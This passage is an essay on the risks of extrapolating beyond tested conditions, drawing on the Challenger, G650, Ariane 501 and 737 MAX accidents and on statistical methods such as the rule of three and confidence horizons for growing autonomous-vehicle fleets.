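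NASA had data from 23 earlier flights, which had launched with joint temperatures between 53 and 81°F, a range of 28 degrees. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 31°F, 22 degrees below that range. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call this an enormous extrapolation.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the teleconference on the evening before the launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. One NASA manager said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he couldn't. Thiokol's managers then left the call for half an hour, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, later explained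 the change of mind: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

Nobody could have proved that, because nobody had launched in such cold. Beyond the verified region there is little evidence either way, so the decision usually goes against whoever bears the burden of proof. Readiness reviews normally put that burden on the people who wanted to fly, but that evening it fell on those who opposed the launch.

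### The flights missing from the graph

The participants had some useful data but looked at only part of it. Seven earlier flights, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, had O-ring damage in the field joints. The coldest had the most damage, but the warmest had the second most, so a graph of these flights was roughly U-shaped. According to Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), reprinted in part in Cherry's *Challenger*, this graph led to the conclusion that there was no evidence of a temperature effect. The graph left out the undamaged flights because people felt that they added no information.

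They had a lot to add. As the Rogers Commission pointed out, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. (The 20 seem to include a flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them, so three of 19 is probably the fairer count.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

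7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.4 per cent.

This slightly overstates the case because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data, but anyone on the call could have done the calculation with a pocket calculator.

### How likely was a disaster?

A trend in damage doesn't say how likely a catastrophe is, because damaged O-rings had always held in the end. An appendix to a later review of shuttle safety, the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, breaks one route to disaster into steps, for a single field joint at 31°F:

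1. Hot gas erodes the first O-ring. The estimate is 95 per cent, from a curve fitted to the 23 flights.
2. Gas gets past the eroded ring. This had happened with seven of 24 eroded rings, or 29 per cent.
3. The gas erodes the second ring too. This had happened in two of seven cases, again 29 per cent.
4. The eroded second ring fails to seal. This had never happened, so the flights give no estimate. Call the probability λ.

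Multiplying these gives a failure chance of 0.079λ for one joint, so the chance that at least one of six joints fails is 1 − (1 − 0.079λ)⁶. That is about 5 per cent if λ is 10 per cent, 11 per cent if λ is 25 per cent, and 39 per cent if the second ring is sure to fail. For a λ of 25 per cent, the appendix gives a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 12 per cent. That interval looks too low, since the appendix's own best estimate is almost at the top of it.

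Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic failure. Waiting until it was 60°F, well inside the tested range, would have cut the risk to about 2 per cent, which is still very high for a crewed vehicle.

Most of the extrapolation is in the first step. The fitted curve gives the probability p that a joint at temperature t suffers erosion:

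p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.17t − 8.3)).

The estimated chance that a given joint erodes is about 1 per cent at 75°F, 5 per cent at 66°F and 33 per cent at 53°F. At 31°F it is 95 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Other reasonable choices give different estimates. Simonoff (1999) counted every kind of damage instead of erosion alone, which adds two joints from a launch at 75°F where soot got past the first ring, and the resulting curve gives about 82 per cent at 31°F. Assuming only that cold never reduces the risk, the chance of erosion at 31°F is at least a third, since two of the six joints eroded at 53°F.

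But the National Academies' appendix also lists three ground firings of the motor, at 40, 45 and 49°F, that caused no O-ring damage. If either fitted curve applied to those firings, the chance that all nine joints escaped damage would have been less than 1 per cent. So either ground firings were easier on the joints than launches, or the curves overstate the effect of cold. Either way, no one had tested a joint at 31°F.

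### A limit that moved

The cold launch was the last of several expansions. The designers had expected no O-ring erosion. When erosion appeared, managers set an acceptable limit, and the Rogers Commission heard that this limit rose with experience. At one stage they predicted a worst case of 0.090 inches in a field joint and believed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches gone, a margin of about 5 per cent. Later tests on rings with pieces cut out raised the amount a ring could lose and still seal to 0.125 inches. The worst erosion seen in a field joint was 0.053 inches, so managers could now cite a safety factor of more than two.

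But in April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches and let gas through to its backup. That July, Boisjoly warned in a memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, that the company could lose a flight and the launch pad. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, and the booster project's manager waived it six times in a row. The senior managers who approved Challenger's launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. In December, while engineers were still looking for a fix, Thiokol asked NASA to close its file on the erosion problem. The engineer who wrote the request told the Commission that he did so because he was asked to.

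The 53°F launch was the coldest so far and had the worst field-joint damage. Flight testers would have treated that as a reason to stop, as they would a damping measurement that drops faster than predicted.

### The G650's stall warning

A Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed on 2 April 2011 in Roswell, New Mexico, while its crew was testing take-offs with one engine out. The right wing stalled as the aircraft left the ground, and the wingtip hit the runway. All four people aboard died.

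A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Close to the ground, a wing produces more lift at a given angle but stalls at a smaller one. Gulfstream's engineers allowed for the smaller stall angle, but not by enough, according to the US accident investigators' report, *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (NTSB, 2012). Earlier flights had established how the aircraft stalled in free air, but the engineers had only predicted how much earlier it would stall near the runway.

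The plan included a safety margin. Code7700, a website for pilots, quotes the test card, which set the stall warning at least one degree below the stall angle near the ground. But engineers had measured that margin from the predicted stall angle. Suppose they predict a stall at 13 degrees and set the warning at 12. If the wing stalls at 11, the warning comes a degree too late. The G650's crew got no warning before the stall for this reason.

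Another error pushed the crew towards the same limit. Gulfstream had promised that the aircraft could take off in 6,000 feet, which required a low speed just after lift-off. The aircraft kept exceeding the target speed. The target rested on a flawed assumption and wasn't achievable, but the team didn't check it with a simulation or a physical calculation. Instead, they kept trying to meet it by changing how the pilots raised the nose. Lift depends roughly on the angle of attack times the square of the speed, so flying 5 per cent slower takes an angle about 11 per cent larger, which leaves less margin before the wing stalls.

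The clearest warning was that the aircraft had rolled unexpectedly during two earlier take-offs, both times because the right outer wing had stalled. Gulfstream did not identify the stalls until after the crash. The NTSB concluded that a thorough analysis at the time could have shown that the predicted stall angle was too high.

The investigators blamed schedule pressure and weak technical oversight for a reluctance to question assumptions or point out odd behaviour. "Deadlines are essential motivators, but safety must always trump schedule," the NTSB's chairman said, as AIN (2012) reported. That is true, but a test director with a deadline would have had more use for a rule forbidding further take-offs until somebody had explained the last uncommanded roll. The crew attempted 12 take-offs on the day of the crash, so there were many chances to apply such a rule. After a pause of several months,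 Gulfstream repeated the tests successfully, and the G650 received its certificate in September 2012.

### Ariane 501 and a number that didn't fit

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket flew normally for 36 seconds. Then both of its inertial reference systems, which track position and motion, failed at almost the same time, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). The rocket swerved and broke up.

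The units and their software came from Ariane 4, where they had worked well. One routine aligned the units before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4 this made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown. It served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the engineers were reluctant to change software with a good record.

The routine converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as quickly as Ariane 4. If the value had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, for example, the conversion would have looked safe, with more than two-thirds of the range unused. A value five times as large would be 50,000, which is over the limit.

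The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that physics limited their size or that the margin was large. For the variable that failed, this reasoning was sound enough for Ariane 4, but the Board found no sign that anybody had checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification.

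The designers had mainly worried about random hardware faults, so they had the primary unit shut down when it met an error and hand over to the backup. But the backup was running the same software on the same flight and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the primary unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

A flight crew watching for gradual deterioration would have seen none, because the conversion works up to 32,767 and fails at 32,768. But engineers could have calculated the margin on paper, or found the fault in a laboratory by running the real unit's software on the new trajectory. BTW Media notes that the full-system tests used simulated outputs in place of the real units. This was partly because the units had already passed their own tests. When investigators later ran the software with data from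 the actual flight, it failed in the same way.

### The 737 MAX and a stronger correction

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added flight-control software, called MCAS, that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusually tight turns at high speed. That version required both a high angle of attack and a high load factor, and could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees.

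Flight tests in 2016 showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS near a stall at low speed. Aerodynamic forces are weaker there, so the tail has to move further, and Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS movement to about 2.5 degrees. Because an aircraft can approach a stall in level flight without a high load factor, Boeing removed the load-factor condition, which left MCAS relying on one angle-of-attack sensor. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it, so several activations could move the tail far more than 2.5 degrees in total.

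Each change made sense for the job MCAS was supposed to do. Together they turned a small correction that needed two signals into a large, repeatable one that a single faulty sensor could set off. Boeing had tested whether MCAS helped in a real stall, but had not properly tested what would happen if it acted when there was no stall. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. In a 2019 report on those assumptions, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't face the false stall warnings and conflicting speed readings that a real crew would have to deal with at the same time.

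On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines crash on 10 March 2019 killed another 157. Boeing and the FAA had examined parts of MCAS, but an international panel of aviation authorities later found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of it as a complete, integrated function.

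There had been several warnings. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before it crashed, and that crew landed safely after switching off the tail's electric motor. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the fleet keep flying with a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on the software.

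The relevant check was to redo the safety assessment when MCAS was given more authority, assuming a failed sensor and a crew with no warning. The MAX had carried passengers for 17 months before the first crash. Those flights gave good evidence about ordinary operation but hardly any about a bad sensor, because very few of them had one. Since Boeing's eventual fix, MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and can't exceed what a pilot can overcome by pulling back on the controls.

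### Which check fits which mistake

The four mistakes call for different remedies, and smaller steps would have helped with only some of them.

| Accident | Mistake | Would smaller steps have helped? | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | A trend carried too far | Yes, because damage became more common in the cold | Plot every flight, and make those who want to launch supply the evidence |
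| G650 | A wrong prediction | Only if the team had explained each surprise | Compare measurements with the prediction after every odd result |
| Ariane 501 | Old software in new conditions | Probably not, because the failure was abrupt | List what the old conditions guaranteed, then test the real software in the new ones |
| 737 MAX | Enlarged authority | Hardly, because the danger appeared only with a sensor fault | Redo the hazard assessment and test with deliberate faults |

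The categories overlap. MCAS's design also applied high-speed assumptions at low speed, and Challenger's managers had a wrong prediction as well as a trend. But sorting the accidents helps show where building up from milder tests doesn't work. Flying Ariane 5 on slightly steeper trajectories, even if practical, would have produced clean results until the overflow. Another year of uneventful MAX flights would have made people more confident without making the next sensor failure any less dangerous.

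The last two mistakes are especially likely with AI systems. Waymo put old driving software in new conditions when it expanded from city streets to freeways. Before letting an agent make payments it previously only proposed, a bank should find out what the agent does when someone feeds it a false invoice, because a thousand correct payments won't show this.

### Similar steps that succeeded

Engineers extrapolate constantly, and it usually works, so the four disasters do not show that the people involved were reckless to extrapolate at all. Gulfstream chose Roswell, at an elevation of 3,671 feet, partly because take-off data from there could support performance figures for airports up to almost 10,000 feet. That is a much larger extrapolation than the one that produced the wrong stall angle, but engineers understand very well how thinner air affects an aircraft.

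Wrong predictions can also be harmless. On the shuttle's first flight in 1981, a flap that helps to balance the vehicle during re-entry had to move about twice as far as predicted. It could move that far, so the two astronauts landed safely. Reusing old software succeeds so often that the Ariane engineers' reluctance to change it was reasonable. Giving software extensive authority over an aircraft can work too. Since 1988 the flight computers of the Airbus A320 have been able to override a pilot who pulls the nose up too far, but they compare three angle-of-attack sensors instead of relying on one.

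In these cases, known physics, spare travel in a flap or extra sensors, and not just optimism, made up for the missing tests. Engineers could have identified these before the flight, so checking for them is a fairer way to judge a decision than looking at the outcome.

The estimates of Challenger's risk deserve some suspicion for the same reason. They were made with the knowledge of which joint had failed, while managers in 1986 had a long list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. But the engineers' objections and the worst damage, which occurred at 53°F, came before the accident, so the case against launching doesn't depend on hindsight.

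The January 1985 launch at 53°F was four degrees colder than any before it. The shuttle returned safely, and a year later Thiokol's engineers were defending 53°F as the limit of experience. If the chance of disaster at 31°F was 13 per cent, about seven in eight launches at that temperature would also have returned safely. A safe return would have made 31°F the new record low, and somebody could have cited it to support a launch at 28°F.

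## How much safe operation justifies how much more

All 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident returned safely, but that record was compatible with a failure chance of more than one in ten per flight. Working out what a clean record rules out and how much further operation it can support takes little more than school algebra, but meeting the assumptions behind the algebra is harder.

### The rule of three

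As described earlier, if n independent trials each carry the same chance q of a mishap, the chance of a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. Here q is unknown, and the larger it is, the luckier the system must have been. To find the largest q that is still believable, set the chance of a clean record to 5 per cent:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a one in 20 chance, so 3/n is a 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate. For 24 shuttle flights it gives 12.5 per cent. (The exact figure is 11.7.)

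If software handles n demands in a row without failing, a demand being an occasion on which it has to act, its failure rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence and below 4.6/n with 99 per cent confidence. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues) gives the example of 4,602 demands without a failure, which puts the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99 per cent confidence. This assumes that the testers notice every failure and that the test cases come up as often as they would in real use. A developer can easily notice a car crash but may never hear that a chatbot gave bad medical advice.

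Driving in America causes about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. After n miles without a death, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the death rate is about 3/n, and at 275 million miles this limit falls to the human rate. Strigini notes in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

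Shorter records provide little evidence about death rates. Koopman (2023) points out that an average driver would probably cause no deaths in 10 million miles of testing. A car ten times as deadly would cause 1.1 deaths on average over that distance, but would still have about a one-in-three chance of causing none.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Derek Jones reasonably asked why anybody would test with only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in just over five months. Strigini replied that judging a fleet already in mass operation is a different problem from deciding whether to allow mass operation. If the cars were three times as deadly as human drivers, about nine people would die in those five months instead of three.

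### Counting exposure condition by condition

Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death, but only 1 million of them in snow. The bound on its overall death rate is 3 per 100 million miles. The bound for snow alone is 3 per million miles, a hundred times higher, because the other 99 million miles aren't direct evidence about driving in snow.

If the operator then moves the fleet north and half its driving is in snow, the bound on its overall death rate rises from 3 to 150 per 100 million miles. (The worst case consistent with the record is that all the danger is in the snow.)

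The human benchmark also depends on the location and the driver. According to Koopman (2024), deaths per mile vary 3.4-fold between US states, and a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times safer than a 16-year-old. Showing that a system matches human drivers in the safest state therefore takes 3.4 times as many miles without a death as showing that it matches them in the most dangerous state.

An operator can't split the record indefinitely, though, because 100 million miles divided equally among 100 conditions leave only a million for each. To count miles in light rain and drizzle together, for example, someone has to argue from engineering knowledge that the car handles both in the same way. Without that argument, it's safer to keep the counts separate.

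### What people knew before the first mile

The rule of three ignores any evidence that a car was designed carefully or tested in a simulator. Bayesian inference takes such evidence into account by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and revising those probabilities as the car's record grows. But engineers can rarely justify a full set of starting probabilities, and if they fill them in with a mathematically convenient curve, they commit themselves to beliefs they don't hold.

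In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors need to state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than an average driver". The method then finds the most pessimistic set of probabilities that fits the statement.

In this example, the worst case is that the remaining 10 per cent of probability falls on a car only just worse than an average driver, because that car takes the longest clean record to rule out. Raising confidence from 90 to 95 per cent means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so the record must be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely from the good car as from the bad one. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. By the same calculation, starting from 50 per cent confidence would take about 273 million miles, and starting from 10 per cent would take about 480 million.

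So good evidence from before the road tests can greatly reduce the test driving required, while weak evidence raises it above what the rule of three requires. But even 69 million miles is far more than a company could drive before deciding whether to enlarge a pilot fleet.

### The confidence horizon

Bishop and colleagues' 2022 paper on confidence bootstrapping simplifies the problem by considering only the period up to the next decision. The confidence horizon is the amount of further operation for which the chance of a mishap stays below a chosen limit.

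Let P be the prior confidence that the system is fault-free, meaning that its design will never cause a mishap. If it does have a fault, it has some fixed chance of a mishap on each trip. Call y the chance that such a faulty system would have survived the past record. If the planned future operation is k times as long as the past, a faulty system survives both with probability y × yᵏ, or y^(k+1). Given that the past was clean, the chance of a clean future is

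R = (P + (1 − P)y^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)y).

Nobody knows y, so the method uses whichever value makes R smallest. This table takes P = 0.9 and k = 5:

| Chance y that a faulty system survived so far | Chance that the system is faulty, given the clean record | Chance that a faulty system has a mishap in the next stretch | Overall chance of a mishap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 41% | 3.7% |
| 0.69 | 7.1% | 84% | 6.0% |
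| 0.5 | 5.3% | 97% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | Almost 100% | 1.1% |

The most dangerous fault is moderately severe, because a more severe one would probably have shown up already and a very mild one will probably stay hidden for a while longer. If R is the chance of no mishap over the next k times as many miles, and y is the chance that a car with the fault would have completed the past record without a mishap, calculus gives R = (k + 1)yᵏ at the minimum. With k = 5 and y = 0.69, R is 0.94. If the past record were 100,000 miles, this worst case would be a car that has a mishap about once every 270,000 miles. Spreading the doubt over several possible failure rates can't give a lower R, because the result would be a weighted average of the values for each rate.

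Bishop and colleagues work out how much prior confidence an operator needs for different multiples of the past record:

| Future operation as a multiple k of the past | P for a 90% chance of no mishap | P for 95% | P for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | 0.0092 | 0.071 | 0.53 |

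An operator who starts with 90 per cent confidence and requires 95 per cent after counting the past record of safe operation can plan for three times as much operation again. The paper's running example rounds this up to five times, which needs a prior confidence of 92 per cent. For ten times the record, the operator needs almost as much confidence beforehand as afterwards, so the record contributes very little. For further operation equal to only 4 per cent of the record, a prior confidence of 7 per cent is enough, so small steps are the best protection against having been too optimistic at the start.

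R depends on the ratio k, not on the length of the record. With P = 0.9, one safe mile justifies three more, just as a million safe miles justify three million. Nearly all of the confidence after one mile comes from P. Before the first mile, the only guarantee is that the chance of a mishap is at most 1 − P, or 10 per cent.

If P really is 0.9, the chance of a mishap at any time in the system's life is at most 10 per cent, because a fault-free system never has one. Combining a worst-case risk of 6 per cent in each of ten rounds would give a 46 per cent chance of at least one mishap. That figure is too high, because no single fault can be the worst case in every round. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns against the related mistake of assuming that the most pessimistic starting probabilities for one question are also the most pessimistic for another.

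### A growing fleet

The horizon is an amount of operation, and a larger fleet uses it up sooner. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate and they all drive equally far, the fleet grows in proportion to time t, and its total mileage grows in proportion to t². Reaching k + 1 times the present mileage takes √(k + 1) times as long as the fleet has existed. Subtracting the time that has already passed leaves a horizon of

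(√(k + 1) − 1) × t.

For k = 5 that is 1.45t, so one clean year supports almost another year and a half. For k = 3, it supports exactly one more year.

When fleet growth speeds up, the horizon shrinks because past mileage built up at the old production rate, while future mileage will build up at the new, higher one. Bishop and colleagues give an example with k = 5, where the horizon is 7.2 years after five years of steady production. Doubling production at that point cuts it to 5.8 years, and quadrupling production cuts it to 4.5. If the fleet doubles every year, the horizon never lengthens. With k = 3, such a fleet always reaches four times its present total mileage in about two years.

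An operator can plan its fleet's growth around this. In another of the paper's examples, five vehicles work in a controlled place such as a mine for two years, building up 120 vehicle-months. With k = 5, that supports another 600 vehicle-months, which would last five vehicles ten years. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up the 600 in about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The slower start leaves more time to find problems before the fleet exceeds the amount of operation its evidence supports.

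For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues don't expect anybody to have much confidence that the design is free of faults. For early tests they substitute a weaker claim, an 80 per cent prior confidence that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. They then require a 90 per cent chance of no accident in each round. The table above gives k = 3, so the test fleet can grow like this:

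| Month | Cars | Clean vehicle-months by the end | Further vehicle-months supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, it will use up the 39 vehicle-months in 4.3 months. The shortcut works only while the claimed accident rate adds little risk of its own. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, the first 100 vehicle-months total a million kilometres, and the claimed rate implies a 1 per cent chance of an accident over that distance. That is small compared with the 10 per cent the operator has accepted, but the chance would no longer be small after a few thousand vehicle-months.

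### What the calculation assumes

Each round of the calculation requires the same system, the same mix of conditions, no mishaps so far, and a justifiable prior confidence.

The first requirement excludes most driverless cars, since their developers keep updating the software. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says every update could invalidate earlier experience. Chambers goes further, saying that changing one line of code or one parameter of a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. That seems too strong, because many changes don't affect safety, but the operator has to show that a particular change doesn't. Bishop and colleagues would still count the old record if the operator could show that the new version is no less safe.

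The mix of conditions can change even when the route map stays the same, for example when other driverless cars join the traffic. The trips also have to be reasonably independent. Suppose a shuttle bus makes 1,000 clean trips, but these are 50 different journeys, each repeated 20 times with the same outcome. The rule of three then bounds the chance of failure at 6 per cent per journey instead of 0.3 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses this problem for systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. As clean tests accumulate, they support equally the idea that the software has no faults and the idea that every test is repeating the first.

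The prior confidence is the hardest to check, and it has been misplaced before. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early space shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, despite expensive development and testing. People had also been confident in the software that destroyed the first Ariane 5, which was certain to fail on that rocket's trajectory.

### Doubt about the safety argument

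Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply the same reasoning to systems that regulators have already approved. Suppose a safety case argues that a new airliner has at most a one in a million chance of an accident per flight, and the assessors are 90 per cent confident that the argument is correct. If it is wrong, they know nothing about the true chance, which could be as high as 1. The most that they can claim about the first flight is

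0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1.

The argument alone can't rule out that one new airliner in ten crashes on its first flight, though nobody believes this, so assessors need other knowledge to rule it out. If they can show that the risk would be at most 1 in 1,000 even if the argument were badly wrong, the bound falls a great deal. For a claim of one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence, the bound becomes about 1 in 100,000, which is still 10,000 times the claimed risk.

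Improving the claim from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly help at this stage. The bound would stay at 1 in 100,000, because almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. It is more useful to reduce the doubt or limit the damage if the main argument fails. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) calls an argument that limits the damage a backup claim. In its airliner example, the main claim is 1 in 10 million, with a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. A passenger then faces a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. If a backup claim guaranteed 1 in 10,000 even when the main claim was wrong, that upper limit would fall to about 1 in 100,000.

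Safe operation also lowers the bound, but slowly. With 80 per cent confidence in a claim of 1 in 100,000, Bishop and colleagues would accept a bound of 1 in 10,000 only after 1,000 accident-free flights. A backup claim helps most during those early flights and stops mattering later. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) concludes that evidence for even modest levels of safety can improve the bounds for early operation.

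In the early 1990s, the software protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant also had a simpler hardware system for which a stronger claim was possible. Regulators accepted the weaker figure, which was possible to check, and extensive tests carried out after the reactor was licensed supported it.

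### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of driverless cars, rejects bootstrapping on mileage, which means using the safe miles driven so far to justify driving more. His talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) argues that this exposes other road users to undue risk, and that adding a prior probability of a perfect system doesn't solve the problem. He makes the same objection to releasing software updates in phases. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), an outline of the argument, says more bluntly that testing for safety with no driver in the car is itself unsafe and that bootstrapping won't fix that.

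In the second month of the test-fleet example, three cars drive 30,000 kilometres between them, and the operator accepts up to a 10 per cent chance of an accident. If that accident is a death, the accepted limit is about 500 times the risk from average American drivers, who would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of causing a death over the same distance. The limit is a worst case and the real risk is probably far lower, but pedestrians have to rely on the developer's prior confidence for that. A small fleet can have a good chance of avoiding any death even if each car is much more dangerous than a human driver.

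Koopman's alternative is to bootstrap on the safety case. Developers would expand the envelope if the evidence still supported the safety case's claims, rather than once the cars had driven far enough. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, had already proposed combining testing with engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture. Koopman (2024) adds that testing alone doesn't make software safe, so engineers should also analyse hazards and hold the system to explicit safety constraints.

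A mileage count and a safety case can treat the same trip differently. If a car drives through a flooded road and comes out undamaged, a mileage count records one more safe trip. If the safety case includes a claim that the car stops for floods, the trip contradicts it, and expansion should wait until somebody finds out why the car didn't stop. Koopman is right about that trip. But a safety case alone isn't enough to determine how many cars to add next month, and the people who write it can be as overconfident as anyone who chooses a value for P.

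Strigini (2025) comes close to answering this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, although not in direct reply to the talk. He agrees with Koopman that the assumptions of an unchanging system and environment are normally wrong, but he still finds the calculation useful because it shows what a record could prove in the best case. If a company's claim fails even under those assumptions, it is overoptimistic. The 2022 paper also presents its mathematics as one part of a safety argument that engineers keep updating, so the two sides are closer than the talk's title suggests.

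It seems best to use the confidence horizon as a limit on growth and never as sufficient permission for it. An operator whose plans exceed the horizon is going too fast by its own assumptions. One who stays within it still has to show that each car is safe enough for the people around it. (Some regulators require a minimum record as well.)

Delay also leads to more deaths if the cars really are safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes one scenario in which cars only 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and save an estimated 1.1 million American lives by 2070. This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't answer Koopman because it assumes the cars are already safer than human drivers, which the early record can't establish.

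### After a mishap

After one mishap caused by the design, the simple calculation gives zero confidence in any future operation. The system clearly isn't fault-free, and because the assessor didn't say how often a faulty system might fail, the worst case is that it fails almost every time.

It can be reasonable for one early accident to undo most of the confidence in a system. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident that a car has one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, and give a 10 per cent chance that it has one per million. An accident in the first 100,000 kilometres is about 95 times as likely from the worse car, so their confidence should fall from 90 to about 9 per cent. A first accident after 50 million kilometres would still point to the better car, because the worse one would have had about 50 accidents by then, while the better one would be expected to have had about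 one at most.

To recover from a failure mathematically, an assessor needs to have said more at the start. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that it takes a stated probability that the failure rate is very low but not zero. Without one, no amount of later success restores any confidence. Their example is software that must have a 99 per cent chance of handling its next 46 demands. The table gives the total number of demands it has to face, including the ones it fails:

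| Failures so far | All failure rates equally likely beforehand | Worst case, with a stated chance of a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Worst case, with a stated chance of a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 40,440 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 86,230 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 | 256,362 |

The stated chances in the last two columns are tiny, to match the assumption in the first, so this is a very sceptical assessor. Even so, the gap between the columns shows that choosing a convenient set of starting probabilities instead of the worst one cuts the required testing by a factor of five to ten.

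After a failure, many engineers would fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that this is more lenient than keeping the whole record and assuming that the fix changed nothing, though it looks strict. If the software fails on demand 1,000, starting again takes 4,602 clean demands. Keeping the record takes 8,229 more, because the failure still counts against the software.

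Repairing a machine-learning system may make it worse, so even assuming that a repair changed nothing can be too optimistic. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to such systems may make the failure rate rise and fall without clear improvement. The operator therefore needs separate evidence that the repair worked and broke nothing else.

Reducing exposure allows time to collect that evidence. In August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its active fleet after one of the company's driverless cars and a fire truck collided and someone was injured.

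### Measuring the steps towards a mishap

Operators can learn how likely accidents are without waiting for them to happen. Bishop and colleagues suggest also counting events that might have caused an accident as "mishaps". That gives much more data, as long as somebody reliably records events in which nobody was hurt.

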